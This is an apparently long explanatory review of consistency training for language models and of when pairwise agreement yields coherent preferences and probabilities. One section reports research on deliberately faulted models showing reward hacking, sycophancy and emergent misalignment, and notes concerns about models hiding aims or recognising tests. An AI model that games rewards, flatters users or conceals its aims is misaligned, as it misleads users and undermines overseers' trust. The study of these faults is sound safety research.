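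*GLUECons* (Rajaby Faghihi, Nafar and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on nine tasks, with the same rules available to both. Solvers that searched for the most probable set of answers satisfying the rules never violated any. Training losses could not guarantee this, but sometimes came very close. On a similar collection of facts about entities, one loss reduced violations from 0.22% to 0.01%.

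Both studies gave the model human-written rules. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) has the model find the relations itself. The model writes a set of claims, then writes statements that each claim implies or contradicts, and estimates the probability that each statement is true. The method chooses the most probable set of truth values that is consistent with these relations, and fine-tunes the model on the result.

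Suppose the model gives probability 0.6 to "Meiji was the last Japanese emperor" and 0.9 to "Meiji was the first emperor of modern Japan", and detects that the two conflict. The most probable combination is that both are true, at 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, but the conflict rules it out. Of the remaining combinations, the most probable is that only the second is true, at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, compared with 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for only the first and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for neither. The training label for the first claim is therefore "false", even though the model gave it probability 0.6. Pres and colleagues describe this as close to one round of projection.

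Akyürek and colleagues applied the method to the language model Llama-2-7B. Its accuracy on a test of factual claims it had not trained on rose from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the step that chooses a consistent set, accuracy rose only to 77.5%. Fine-tuning the model on just its own initial claims, without any implications or contradictions, raised accuracy to 80.0%, which was not significantly worse than the full method.

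They also measured coherence on 250 pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, such as "Zendaya grew up in the United States" and "Zendaya grew up in Scotland". The model labeled both claims true in 34.4% of pairs before training and 19.2% after. But the published accuracies imply that the share it labeled both false rose from 18.4% to 27.6%. Calling both false isn't always a contradiction, since a person can grow up in neither country, but one of the answers is wrong. A version of the method that used only contradictions reduced the "both true" share further, to 12.0%, and raised the "both false" share to 36.8%. So part of the decline in contradictions came from a greater tendency to answer "false".

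The method did better than ordinary fine-tuning at carrying new facts over to related questions. For example, a model that learns of a new prime minister should also change its answer about who the prime minister's spouse is. After ordinary fine-tuning on ten new facts, Llama-2-7B answered 0.7% of such follow-up questions correctly, while the best version of the consistency method reached 41.7%. With a thousand new facts, the figures were 4.1% and 15.4%.

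Reversed facts were harder. A model that has learned the name of someone's mother often can't name the mother's child. The method raised accuracy on such questions from 2.2% to 48.3%. Accuracy rose only from 3.7% to 10.7% when the model had learned a name followed by a description, such as "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany", and had to supply the name from the description. The training also included only implications one step from each claim, leaving out longer chains of reasoning that could produce a conflict.

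### Ignoring irrelevant cues

A model can be trained for invariance with two versions of a prompt and no list of rules. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua and colleagues (2024) record a model's answer, including its reasoning, to a question with no biasing cue. They then add a cue, such as the user's opinion, and fine-tune the model to give the original answer anyway. The method doesn't require knowing which answer is correct.

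Chua and colleagues trained a model against one kind of bias and found that biased reasoning also decreased for the eight others they tested. This is better evidence of transfer than testing on new entities or new claims, because the test cues worked differently from the training cue. But training and testing used the same relation, that adding an irrelevant cue should not change the answer. Some biases are also hard to train against directly. For example, a model may prefer whichever option comes first, and a multiple-choice question has to list its options in some order.

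Irpan and colleagues (2025) developed a version, activation consistency training, that also trains for invariance to a cue but compares internal values instead of answers. According to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), this method records the network's internal values at every layer while it reads the clean prompt. It then adjusts the weights to bring the values for the prompt with the cue closer to the recorded ones, using squared distance or a similar measure.

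Pres and colleagues hope that training models on some relations will lead them to respect other relations, much as a model trained on a limited set of instructions learns to follow many others. Their paper reports no experiment that tests this. The studies described here show that a trained relation can carry over to new entities, new claims and new cues, which supports premise 4 for cases that resemble the training data. The evidence for transfer between different kinds of relation is the effect of symmetry training on transitivity, but a greater tendency to answer "neutral" probably explains much of that effect.

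### Agreement without truth

A model can satisfy many relations without having learned any facts. If it answers no to every question, it never accepts the "if" part of a rule, so it never violates an implication, and no cue changes its answers. If it gives every statement a probability of 0.5, the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as required. Li and colleagues found that without labels, their losses could push every answer to "neutral". Pres and colleagues expect a similar problem with models that avoid contradicting themselves by giving overly cautious answers, so they recommend training for helpfulness and specific answers at the same time.

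Consistency can still improve accuracy if correct answers support one another. Akyürek and colleagues prove this for a simplified version of their method. Suppose the model's initial claims are correct with probability at least 0.8. Training on their implications then helps with a question if seeing a correct related claim raises, on average, the probability of the right answer by a factor of at least 1/0.8, or 1.25. For a question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time, seeing a correct related claim would have to raise this to 75%. If the initial claims are mostly wrong, or unrelated to the question, the proof gives no reason to expect an improvement.

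Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to use the relation between a statement and its negation to find out what a language model represents as true. They reasoned that if a feature represents truth, the probabilities it gives for a statement and its negation should add up to 1. They trained a small classifier, without labels, on the model's internal values for pairs of opposite statements. One term of the loss penalized probabilities that didn't add up to 1, and a second penalized uncertain answers, because otherwise the classifier could have minimized the loss by answering 0.5 for everything.

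Farquhar and colleagues (2023) replied that arbitrary features behave this way too. Suppose each yes-or-no question appears in two versions, one followed by "yes" and the other by "no". A classifier could give probability 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version if the question mentions a city, and the reverse if it doesn't. Every pair adds up to 1 and no answer is uncertain, so the loss is zero, but the classifier's output has nothing to do with truth. A low loss therefore can't show that the classifier has found what the model represents as true. Which feature it finds depends on which one is easiest to learn from the model's internal values.

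### Consistent training of misaligned models

If a model already behaves badly, training it to agree with itself may make the bad behavior more regular. Africa and Mani tested this on 108 models that they had deliberately given faults, starting from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each had one of four faults:

- *reward hacking*, or getting a high score without doing the task, for example by writing code that returns the expected test results
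- *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful material, such as risky financial advice, produces harmful behavior more broadly
- *sycophancy*, tested by asking the model to confirm wrong answers to greatest-common-divisor problems
- *spurious correlation*, in which the model judges restaurant reviews by a misleading feature, such as whether they mention the ambiance

They then applied seven methods. Two were the methods for ignoring cues, from Chua and colleagues and from Irpan and colleagues. The other five produce answers and fine-tune the model on them. One picks the most probable of three answers, and another uses a separate network to pick among answers generated in different ways. A third keeps only answers that agree across formats. In the fourth, the model revises its own draft, and in the fifth, it grades its own answer.

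The table gives the share of runs in which the fault became less frequent, so 50% means no overall tendency. For the two cue methods, it also gives the average change in percentage points.

| Fault | All methods | Matching answers (Chua and colleagues) | Matching internal values (Irpan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | 95% (−48.5) | 100% (−55.2) |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | 95% (−17.5) | 95% (−17.2) |
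| Spurious correlation | 50% | 70% (−13.2) | 30% (+9.5) |
| Sycophancy | 25% | 35% (+10.0) | 10% (+18.8) |

Among the other five methods, choosing between differently generated answers and revising a draft did best against reward hacking. Africa and Mani give two figures, 80% and 74%, for the share of runs in which these methods reduced it. All seven methods increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it, though the split was close to even for choosing between differently generated answers, which reduced it in 42% of runs.

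Sycophancy increased here, unlike in the earlier work on ignoring cues, because the models started out differently. Irpan and colleagues trained ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts were usually not sycophantic, so copying those answers reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, often even on clean prompts, so training taught them to repeat the fault. A model that agrees with every user, however the question is put, serves a single end, so this training may have produced a more coherent agent.

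### Selection and self-training

The way some methods select answers may be one cause of these changes. Suppose a method generates k answers, gives each a score s, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned. Africa and Mani prove that if η never decreases as s increases, the selected answer is at least as likely to be misaligned as an ordinary one, and the risk doesn't fall as k grows. If η never increases, the reverse holds.

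For example, suppose that half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one, and that 30% of the high-scoring answers and 10% of the low-scoring ones are misaligned. Without selection, an answer is misaligned 20% of the time. With k = 3, at least one answer has a high score with probability 7/8, so the selected answer is misaligned with probability 7/8 × 0.3 + 1/8 × 0.1 = 27.5%. If both groups were misaligned equally often, selection would not change the misalignment rate.

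Most of the experiments were closer to the second case. Africa and Mani found that misalignment usually varied by less than ten percentage points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers. In a reward-hacking test, generating a single answer, which leaves nothing to select, worked about as well as generating up to 16. They conclude that most of the effect comes from fine-tuning on text whose distribution differs from the model's usual output. The strong result from fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on its own initial claims fits this explanation.

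Sycophancy was an exception. Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on their single most probable answers, without scoring or revising them. Reward hacking fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, but sycophancy hardly changed on average (−0.7 points). Selecting the most probable of three answers raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and revising drafts raised it by 7.8. They attribute the increase to selection and scoring, but revising a draft involves neither, so revision must also matter.

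They suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary from one answer to the next and strengthens stable ones. To test this, they compared how an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model answered the same prompts. The two models' distributions differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms.

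The starting model and its size also mattered. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in versions of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained on human preferences, but lowered it by only 0.2 points in versions that had. At 70 billion parameters, the methods eliminated emergent misalignment but increased reward hacking. Africa and Mani call the large-model results exploratory because they ran each large model only once.

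Consistency training also increased the faulty models' compliance with harmful requests, an effect that the four faults don't cover. Before the training, the models almost never complied with a standard set of these requests, with an average score of 0.003. Afterwards the average was 0.113, and scores had risen in 489 of 494 runs.

Africa and Mani did not test models that deliberately hide their aims, but they expect such concealment to be a coherent fault, the kind that consistency training tends to strengthen. Pres and colleagues also warn that if training demands consistency across very many situations, the most compact solution may be for a network to represent what it is and how it tends to behave. That representation could help a misaligned model recognize when it is being tested. They still expect consistent models to be easier to oversee, because a model trained to describe its own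 behavior accurately might report that it intends to deceive.

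## Why agreement on pairs does not add up to a coherent whole

Consistency training rewards agreement among a few answers at a time, usually two or three. Premise 3 holds only if agreement within these small groups guarantees that all the answers together fit one ranking of the options or one joint probability distribution. Whether it does depends on which groups the training checks, and the conditions are stricter for probabilities than for preferences.

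### Choices between every pair

The simplest check on a preference is a *swap test*, which offers the same two options in both orders and requires the same choice each time. Suppose a policy compares job offers on pay, location and interest, and picks whichever offer is better on at least two of the three. It meets three offers with these positions on each criterion:

| Offer | Pay | Location | Interest |
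|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

The policy takes A over B because of pay and interest, B over C because of pay and location, and C over A because of location and interest. It ignores the order of presentation, so it passes every swap test. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but together they form a cycle. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, note that anyone who judges by several criteria can end up with such a cycle, just as a majority of voters can.

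Ten options form 45 pairs, and a swap test allows either choice in each pair, so there are 2^45 possible patterns, or about 35 trillion. Only 10! (3,628,800) of these are rankings, about one in ten million. If coin flips decided the 45 choices, each triple of options would form a cycle with probability 1/4, so about 30 of the 120 triples would be cyclic.

If the agent strictly prefers one option in every pair, checking every triple for cycles is enough to tell whether its choices are coherent. Suppose there are no such cycles and x beats y. Then x must also beat any option z that y beats, because otherwise x, y and z would form a cycle. Since x also beats y itself, it has at least one more win than y. The agent therefore chooses the option with more wins in every pair, so the number of wins is a utility function that fits every choice.

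The win counts also determine how many triples are cyclic. A triple without a cycle has exactly one option that beats the other two, and an option with w wins beats both others in w(w−1)/2 triples. Summing this over all options gives the number of triples without a cycle, and subtracting that sum from the total number of triples gives the number of cyclic ones. Jiang and colleagues give an equivalent formula from the statisticians Kendall and Smith. Checking all 120 triples of ten options therefore takes only 45 comparisons and some arithmetic, without examining each triple separately.

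Sampling triples at random is a weaker check. If choices follow a perfect ranking of ten options, except that the worst option beats the best, each of the eight options in between forms a cycle with those two, so 8 of the 120 triples are cyclic, or one in 15. With 100 options, the same exception makes 98 of the 161,700 triples cyclic, or one in 1,650.

### Missing comparisons

The proof fails if some pairs have never been compared. Suppose ten options are arranged in a ring, and each is compared only with its two neighbors. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and so on until the tenth beats the first. All ten choices pass the swap test, and there are no triples to check because no three options have all been compared with one another. An agent with these preferences is still open to a money pump of ten trades.

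A trained network can compare any two of the ten options, including the 35 pairs that are not neighbors on the ring and were missing from its training. Whatever it chose for those pairs, at least one triple would be cyclic. If none were, the choices would rank all ten options, which is impossible because the choices around the ring already form a cycle.

Jiang and colleagues found a general condition for when triples are enough, using *margins* instead of bare choices. Let m(A, B) be the most an agent would pay to have A instead of B or, if it prefers B, minus the most it would pay to have B instead of A. The margins are coherent if each option has a score s such that m(A, B) = s(A) − s(B). The margins around any loop then add up to zero, like the changes in height on a walk that ends where it began. Draw each option as a point and each comparison as a line, and fill in every triangle of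 lines. If no loop in the figure goes around a hole, and the margins add up to zero on every triangle, then they fit a set of scores. Triples are therefore enough when every pair is compared, but not for a ring of ten, which has a hole in the middle.

The condition can hold even when most of the data are missing. In the Netflix ratings that Jiang and colleagues examined, more than 99% of the possible customer ratings were missing. But fewer than 0.22% of the movie pairs lacked a comparison, because two movies count as compared if even one customer has rated both.

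Jiang and colleagues warn that no such result holds for bare choices. For example, four options can form a ring in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, while a fifth option, H, beats all four. The comparisons form four triangles, each made of H and two neighbors in the ring. Together the triangles fill the ring, leaving no hole. H beats both of the other options in every triangle, so no triangle is a cycle, and checking the triangles one by one misses the cycle around the ring.

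Recording the margin of each preference would have exposed the cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each by 1, and H also beats A by 1. For the margins in triangle HAB to add up, H must beat B by 2. Triangles HBC and HCD then require H to beat C by 3 and D by 4. The last triangle, HDA, requires H to beat A by 5, which contradicts the original margin of 1. A training scheme that records only which option the model chose would miss this contradiction unless it also compared A with C or B with D.

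### Errors that add up around a loop

Training leaves small errors, so suppose each margin is within δ of the difference between two scores. Around a loop of L comparisons, the score differences cancel but the errors remain, so the total can be as large as Lδ. With a tolerance of one cent per comparison, an agent can lose up to a dollar each time it goes around a loop of 100 trades. Independent random errors partly cancel, so their typical total grows only with the square root of L, to about ten cents here. But an opponent who chooses the loop can look for one where the errors all have the same sign.

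A tolerance on triples has a similar effect. If an agent has a margin for every pair, a loop of L options can be cut into L − 2 triangles that share a corner. When each triangle's margins add up to within δ of zero, the loop's total is within (L − 2)δ of zero. With ten options, the total reaches this limit if the first option has a margin of zero against each of the others and, among the other nine, every earlier option beats every later one by δ. The total for each triple is then exactly δ from zero, and the total for the loop through all ten in order is 8δ from zero.

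These margins are nevertheless close to coherent. Give each option a score equal to its average margin over all n options, counting its margin over itself as zero. A line of algebra then gives

m(A, B) − [s(A) − s(B)] = (1/n) Σ_C [m(A, B) + m(B, C) + m(C, A)],

where the sum runs over every option C. The expression in brackets on the right is the amount by which the triple A, B, C misses zero, so it is at most δ in size. The terms for C = A and C = B are zero. Every margin therefore lies within δ of a difference between scores, however many options there are. An agent that chose by the scores would make the same choice in every pair whose margin was larger than δ.

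So premise 3 holds approximately for preferences when every pair has a margin and every triple nearly adds up. An agent with such preferences can still lose more than δ over a long loop, but only because it makes many trades and loses a little on each.

When some comparisons are missing, Jiang and colleagues find the scores by least squares, minimizing the sum of the squared differences between the margins and the score differences. Their method, HodgeRank, splits any set of margins into three parts: a ranking, which fits the scores exactly; local cycles, which come from triples whose margins don't add up to zero; and long cycles, which add up to zero on every triple but not around some longer loop.

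Suppose A beats B by 3, B beats C by 3, and A and C are tied. The average margins give A, B and C scores of 1, 0 and −1. By these scores, A should beat B by 1 and C by 2, and B should beat C by 1. The remainder is a local cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2. The squared margins sum to 18, of which the scores account for 6 and the local cycle for 12, so the scores describe these preferences poorly. In a ring of ten options where each beats the next by 1, all the scores are equal and the whole pattern is a long cycle.

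The split also shows which parts of a ranking to trust. When most of the inconsistency is in local cycles, Jiang and colleagues expect the ranking to be unreliable for similar options but reliable for very different ones. Gourmets might have no consistent order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet agree that they prefer the second three foods to the first three.

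Finding the scores for n options takes on the order of n³ steps. Separating local cycles from long ones can take on the order of n⁹ steps if nearly every triple has been compared, though it takes fewer if comparisons are missing. For 100 options, the first task takes about a million steps and the second up to about a billion billion. A training scheme can avoid the separation by comparing every pair, which makes long cycles impossible. A network that scores each option by one number also avoids it, because its preferences contain no cycles.

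### Probabilities for every pair

Beliefs can also be consistent on every pair without being coherent as a whole. Suppose three committee members will each vote yes or no. An agent gives each of them a 50% chance of voting yes, and is certain that any two will vote differently. For each pair, its table of probabilities gives 1/2 to yes–no, 1/2 to no–yes, and 0 to the other two combinations. Each table is a valid probability distribution, and any two tables give the same probabilities for the member they share. But no joint distribution over the three votes produces all three tables, because with only two ways to vote, at least two members must vote the same way.

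The agent is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however the committee votes. It will pay $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if the first two members vote differently, and the same for each of the other two pairs, for a total of $3. If the committee splits, exactly two pairs differ, so the agent gets $2 back and loses $1. If the vote is unanimous, it gets nothing back and loses all $3.

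Less extreme beliefs can have the same fault. If the agent thinks each pair will differ with probability 0.7, it pays $2.10 for the tickets and again gets back at most $2. Let d be the probability that a pair differs. Three such tables are coherent only if

d(A, B) + d(B, C) + d(A, C) ≤ 2

and no single d is larger than the sum of the other two. When each vote has a 50% chance of being yes, these conditions are also sufficient. If one plots the three values of d as a point in a cube, the coherent points form a tetrahedron that fills a third of it. The pair tables are valid and agree about single votes everywhere in the cube, so two thirds of the beliefs that pass those checks are incoherent.

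Larger loops have conditions of the same type. *Automorphism Groups of Graphical Models and Lifted Variational Inference* (2012) derives them from the fact that, in any outcome, an even number of neighboring pairs around a loop differ. The number is even because the loop ends at the member where it began, so every switch from yes to no must be matched by a switch back. So if ten members sit in a ring, an agent can't coherently be certain that nine neighboring pairs will agree and the tenth will differ. Any nine of its ten tables fit a joint distribution, so the contradiction appears only when all ten are checked together.

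When an agent has compared every pair of options, checking each triple is enough to show that its preferences are coherent, but checking triples is not enough for probabilities, even when the agent has assigned one to every pair. Suppose five members vote, each with a 50% chance of voting yes, and the agent thinks each of the ten pairs will differ with probability 2/3. Its probabilities for any four members are coherent, because they fit a joint distribution in which two vote yes, two vote no, and every such split is equally likely. But among all five members, at most six pairs can differ, which happens when the vote is three to two. If the agent pays 2/3 of a dollar per pair for tickets that each pay $1 if that pair differs, the ten tickets cost $6.67 and pay at most $6, so it loses at least 67 cents.

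The same construction works for any odd number of members. With eleven members and a probability of 5/9 that each pair differs, every group of ten is coherent, but the agent pays $30.56 for tickets that return at most $30. Checking groups of any fixed size therefore cannot guarantee coherence for every number of events. The sure loss also becomes a smaller share of the stake as the number of members grows, so failures in larger groups are hard to see in any single table.

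### When local tables extend to a whole

Statisticians have studied this gap because they often use pair tables in place of a joint distribution. The *marginal polytope* is the set of all collections of tables that come from some joint distribution. The *local polytope* is the set of all collections that pass the local checks, meaning every probability is non-negative, each table adds up to 1, and any two tables agree about the variables they share. The marginal polytope lies inside the local polytope.

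The local polytope is attractive because it is much simpler. *MAP estimation via agreement on (hyper)trees* notes that the number of conditions defining it grows only polynomially with the number of variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables have 435 pair tables with a total of 1,740 entries, whereas a joint distribution over them has more than a billion. Wainwright and Jordan (2008) give the general theory in *Graphical Models, Exponential Families, and Variational Inference*. The two polytopes are the same when the pairs form a tree (a graph with no loops). *Alternating Directions Dual Decomposition* (2012) points out that they generally differ even on small graphs with loops.

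This difference matters when planning with the tables. A program that maximizes the expected number of disagreements among the three committee members gets 2 over the marginal polytope and 3 over the local one. With the local polytope, it would be planning for an outcome that can't happen, much as Q-learning under delusional bias optimizes for a reward that no available policy earns.

On a tree, one can build the joint distribution by gluing the tables together. If one table covers A and B and another covers B and C, the formula

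P(a, b, c) = P(a, b) P(b, c) / P(b)

gives a joint distribution that matches both. In the committee example, gluing the first two tables gives probability 1/2 to yes–no–yes and 1/2 to no–yes–no. A and C then always vote the same way, and this is why the third table can't be added. When the two tables leave some freedom, the formula picks the joint distribution with the highest entropy, which assumes no connection between A and C beyond what B explains. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, prove this and trace it to earlier work.

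The Soviet mathematician Nikolai Vorob'ev worked out exactly when tables that agree locally, over groups of any size, can always be combined into a joint distribution. According to *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021), he stated the theorem in 1959 and published a proof in 1962. The tables can always be combined if the groups are *acyclic*, and for any other arrangement of groups, some tables agree locally but can't be combined. A simple test for this is to keep deleting any variable that appears in only one group and any group that lies inside another, until neither step is possible. The groups are acyclic if nothing is left.

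For the chain AB, BC, CD, the procedure first deletes A, which leaves B alone in its group. That group lies inside BC, so the procedure deletes it too, then removes the rest of the chain in the same way. For AB, BC, AC, the procedure stops at once because each variable appears in two groups and no group lies inside another. If there is also a table for all three variables, the pairs all lie inside it and the procedure deletes everything. But that table is already a joint distribution, so applying the theorem here only means checking all three variables together.

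Database researchers discovered the same condition independently in 1983, while studying when separate tables of records could all come from one large table. Atserias and Kolaitis report that the database researchers were apparently unaware of Vorob'ev's work, and prove a theorem that covers both cases. The condition is the same because a loop can contain a contradiction whether the entries are probabilities or records of what is possible.

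Enlarging the groups can make any set of them acyclic, but larger groups need larger tables. *Necessary and sufficient condition for contextuality from incompatibility* (2018) proves a version of this for graphs. If every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut between two that aren't neighbors, tables over the fully connected groups always extend. A ring of ten becomes such a graph when lines from one corner divide it into eight triangles. Eight tables with eight entries each are then enough, or 64 numbers instead of 1,024. But if all 45 pairs among ten variables are already linked, the ten variables form a single fully connected group, which needs the full table. The graph's treewidth determines the size of the largest table needed, and it also governs how much computation an exact check on a set of choices takes.

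Premise 3 is therefore strongest for beliefs about loosely connected matters. If each belief bears directly on only one or two others, and the links form no loops, a model that gets every small table right has a coherent set of beliefs. An agent's beliefs about the same people, places and events rarely meet these conditions.

### What random checks can establish

In some problems, a few random checks do give reliable information about a whole that is too large to examine. The best-known example is a test that Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published in the early 1990s. It applies to a function f that takes a string of bits and returns one bit. The function is *linear* if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all strings x and y, where addition is bit by bit and 1 + 1 = 0. A linear function returns 1 if the number of ones in some fixed set of positions is odd, and 0 if it is even.

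The test picks x and y at random and checks the equation for them, which requires evaluating f three times. A later, sharper form of the theorem shows that if f differs from every linear function on at least 5% of inputs, each check fails with probability at least 5%. A hundred independent checks would then all pass with probability below 0.6%. The same number of checks gives this bound for 20-bit strings, which have about a million possible values, and for 200-bit strings.

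The linearity test works because every input is checked with every other input. For a given x, each y gives an estimate of the correct value at x, f(x + y) − f(y). When nearly all checks pass, nearly all of these estimates agree, and the majority values form a linear function. A ring of ten options lacks this overlap because no two of its comparisons share a triple.

Margins between options have a similar guarantee, which follows from the formula for average scores. Add up the three margins around each triple that contains a given pair, and the average of these sums is the gap between the pair's margin and its score difference. So if the sum for a randomly chosen triple is δ away from zero on average, a randomly chosen margin is, on average, within δ of the difference given by a single set of scores. A designer can estimate δ from a few hundred triples without comparing every pair.

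Both guarantees hold for most inputs, but not all, under the distribution that supplied the checks. A function that passes a hundred linearity checks may still be wrong on 1% of strings, and a policy whose triples nearly always add up may still have one badly reversed pair. The guarantees also depend on drawing the checks from all possible triples. If a designer takes triples only from options that often appear together, the result doesn't cover a comparison between two that don't.

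### What training would have to check

For preferences, the requirements are manageable. Training needs swap tests, so that each pair gets the same answer in either order, and triples drawn from all the options, including combinations that would never appear together in ordinary data. Where possible, it should compare margins, such as the log odds of choosing one option over the other, because margins can be inconsistent even when the choices are consistent. The error allowed per comparison must also suit the longest loop that matters. For a loop of 100 comparisons, it must stay below 0.01 to keep the possible loss around the loop below one unit.

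Li and colleagues' training on textual inference comes close to this design. Their symmetry loss is a swap test: if one sentence contradicts another, the second must also contradict the first. The three pairs in a triple of sentences can be labeled in 27 ways, and four transitivity rules exclude six of them. These rules also cover longer chains, because the model can label any two sentences. In a chain of entailments, one triple links the first sentence to the third, and another extends the link to the fourth. But the sentences in each triple shared a topic, so the losses did not cover chains that moved between topics.

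When the links among events form loops, agreement on pairs does not guarantee coherent probabilities, so training has to check the loops as well. A single loop of ten yes-or-no events has 512 conditions, one for each way of choosing an odd number of its ten pairs, and the number of conditions grows exponentially with the length of the loop. *Efficiently Searching for Frustrated Cycles in MAP Inference* (2012) describes earlier work that avoids testing them all by treating the search for the most violated condition as a shortest-path problem, which can be solved in polynomial time. A training procedure could use such a search to pick the loop that most needs correcting.

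Even this check would miss the contradiction among the five committee members, because their tables satisfy every loop condition and the fault shows up only when all five votes are checked together. When many events bear on one another, the groups that must be checked to guarantee coherence can be as large as the whole set, and the size of a table doubles with each added event. The general score that Pres and colleagues propose for consistency training accepts groups of any size, so it could include these checks. The designer still has to decide which groups to score, and for densely linked beliefs no computationally practical choice covers every contradiction.

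## Building coherence into the architecture

A designer can build a network so that it can't produce some contradictions, rather than relying on training to remove them. An *architectural guarantee* is a property that holds for every setting of a network's weights because of the network's design. It holds even on inputs that training didn't cover, where a trained tendency may fail because it depends on the weights that training reached. Premises 3 and 4 are therefore no longer needed for that property. But the guarantee also holds before training, when the weights are random, so it doesn't make the network's answers accurate.

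### One number per option

The simplest design for preferences is a network that takes a description of one option and returns a score s. The agent chooses the option with the highest score. Cyclic preferences would require s(A) > s(B) > s(C) > s(A), which no three numbers satisfy. Ranking the options takes one forward pass per option.

Reward models, which developers train on human comparisons to rate a language model's answers, usually have this design. They commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer A to B is

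1 / (1 + e^(−[s(A) − s(B)])).

The log odds are then s(A) − s(B), so the margins around any loop add up to zero.

However, the network scores descriptions, and one outcome can have several. Suppose it gives a score of 5 to a treatment described as "saves 90 of 100 patients", 3 to the same treatment described as "loses 10 of 100 patients", and 4 to a different treatment. An agent that holds the first treatment, described as losing 10 patients, will pay to swap it for the different one, then pay again to swap back when the first is described as saving 90. The agent's choices among treatments therefore form a cycle, even though the scores don't.

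The guarantee also disappears if the network's score for one option can depend on the other options. When comparing options in pairs, the network can then score A above B, B above C, and C above A. This can happen when a language model picks from a list in its prompt, because it processes the whole list before it answers. To keep the guarantee, a designer has to score each option separately in a fixed context. The preferences are then coherent within that context, but a change in the conversation that should be irrelevant can still reverse them.

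Sometimes the cycles are real. Suppose a third of people judge three job offers by pay, a third by location and a third by interest, with the rankings from the earlier example. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three offers the same score and so predicts an even split for every pair.

Some researchers therefore use general preference models, which take both options as input. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), Yifan Zhang and colleagues represent each option by a vector instead of a single number. In two dimensions, the three offers could be evenly spaced points on a circle, with the margin between two offers equal to the sine of the angle from one to the other. Each offer then beats the next by 0.87. Swapping two options reverses the sign of the margin, so the model passes every swap test by design,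 but it can still produce cycles like this one.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2023) trains a policy against such a model, aiming for answers that people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. For the three job offers, this means recommending each one a third of the time. That may be a fair way to serve people who disagree, but it gives up the idea that the policy maximizes one utility function.

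A network that gives each option a single score also can't represent two options as incomparable. Someone might have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none if the law job paid $100 more. But if the network scores the two careers equally and its scores rise with pay, the extra $100 makes law score higher.

### One joint distribution

For beliefs, the corresponding design is a single model of the joint distribution that supplies every probability. A *probabilistic circuit* is a network made only of simple distributions, products and weighted averages. Take the three committee members again, and let a circuit average two cases with equal weight. In one case, each member independently votes yes with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.2. The probability that the first two members both vote yes is

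0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.425.

To ignore a member's vote, the circuit replaces that member's factor with 1. The probability that the first member votes yes is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, and the probability that the second votes yes given that the first does is 0.425 / 0.55, or about 0.77.

One pass through the circuit gives the probability of any partial set of votes, and two passes give a conditional probability. This works because products combine only parts of the circuit that cover different variables, and averages combine only parts that cover the same variables. No setting of the weights could make the circuit assign probability 1 to disagreement in each of the three pairs of members, as the incoherent agent in the earlier example did. But some distributions need an impractically large circuit, and finding the most probable combination of votes can still be hard.

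*Masked language models*, such as BERT, have no such guarantee. They learn to fill in hidden words, and each pattern of hidden words is a separate question. Suppose a two-word phrase begins with "hot" or "iced" and ends with "tea" or "coffee", and a model gives these probabilities:

- "hot" before "tea": 0.8
- "hot" before "coffee": 0.5
- "tea" after "hot": 0.5
- "tea" after "iced": 0.5

Each answer is reasonable, but no joint distribution produces all four. By the first two, changing "coffee" to "tea" multiplies the odds of "hot" by 4. By the last two, changing "iced" to "hot" leaves the odds of "tea" the same. In any joint distribution, both factors equal

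P(hot tea) P(iced coffee) / [P(iced tea) P(hot coffee)],

so they would have to match. Tom Young and Yang You (2022), in *On the Inconsistencies of Conditionals Learned by Masked Language Models*, found conflicts of this kind in trained models.

Models that generate text from left to right avoid this because they define a single joint distribution over texts, whatever their weights. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. But many different texts can state the same fact, and having a single joint distribution doesn't ensure that the probabilities of those texts are consistent with each other about that fact.

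*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the probabilities of pretrained models respect logical connections between sentences. For example, "alcohol" should be a likely ending for "When driving, it is not safe to drink" and for "It is not true that when driving it is safe to drink", but an unlikely ending for "When driving, it is safe to drink". The models did poorly on tests of negation, mutually exclusive statements and consistency, and larger models satisfied some of the constraints less often than smaller ones. The models' probabilities for texts were coherent by design, but their beliefs about what the texts meant were not coherent.

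### Distances that obey the triangle inequality

Plans obey a local rule, the *triangle inequality*, that a designer can build into the architecture. If the fastest route from A to B takes 3 minutes and the fastest from B to C takes 4, the fastest from A to C can't take more than 7, because one could always go through B. The time can depend on the direction, since going uphill is slower than coming down. A *quasimetric* is a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but may differ by direction, and the least time or effort needed to get from one state to another is always a quasimetric.

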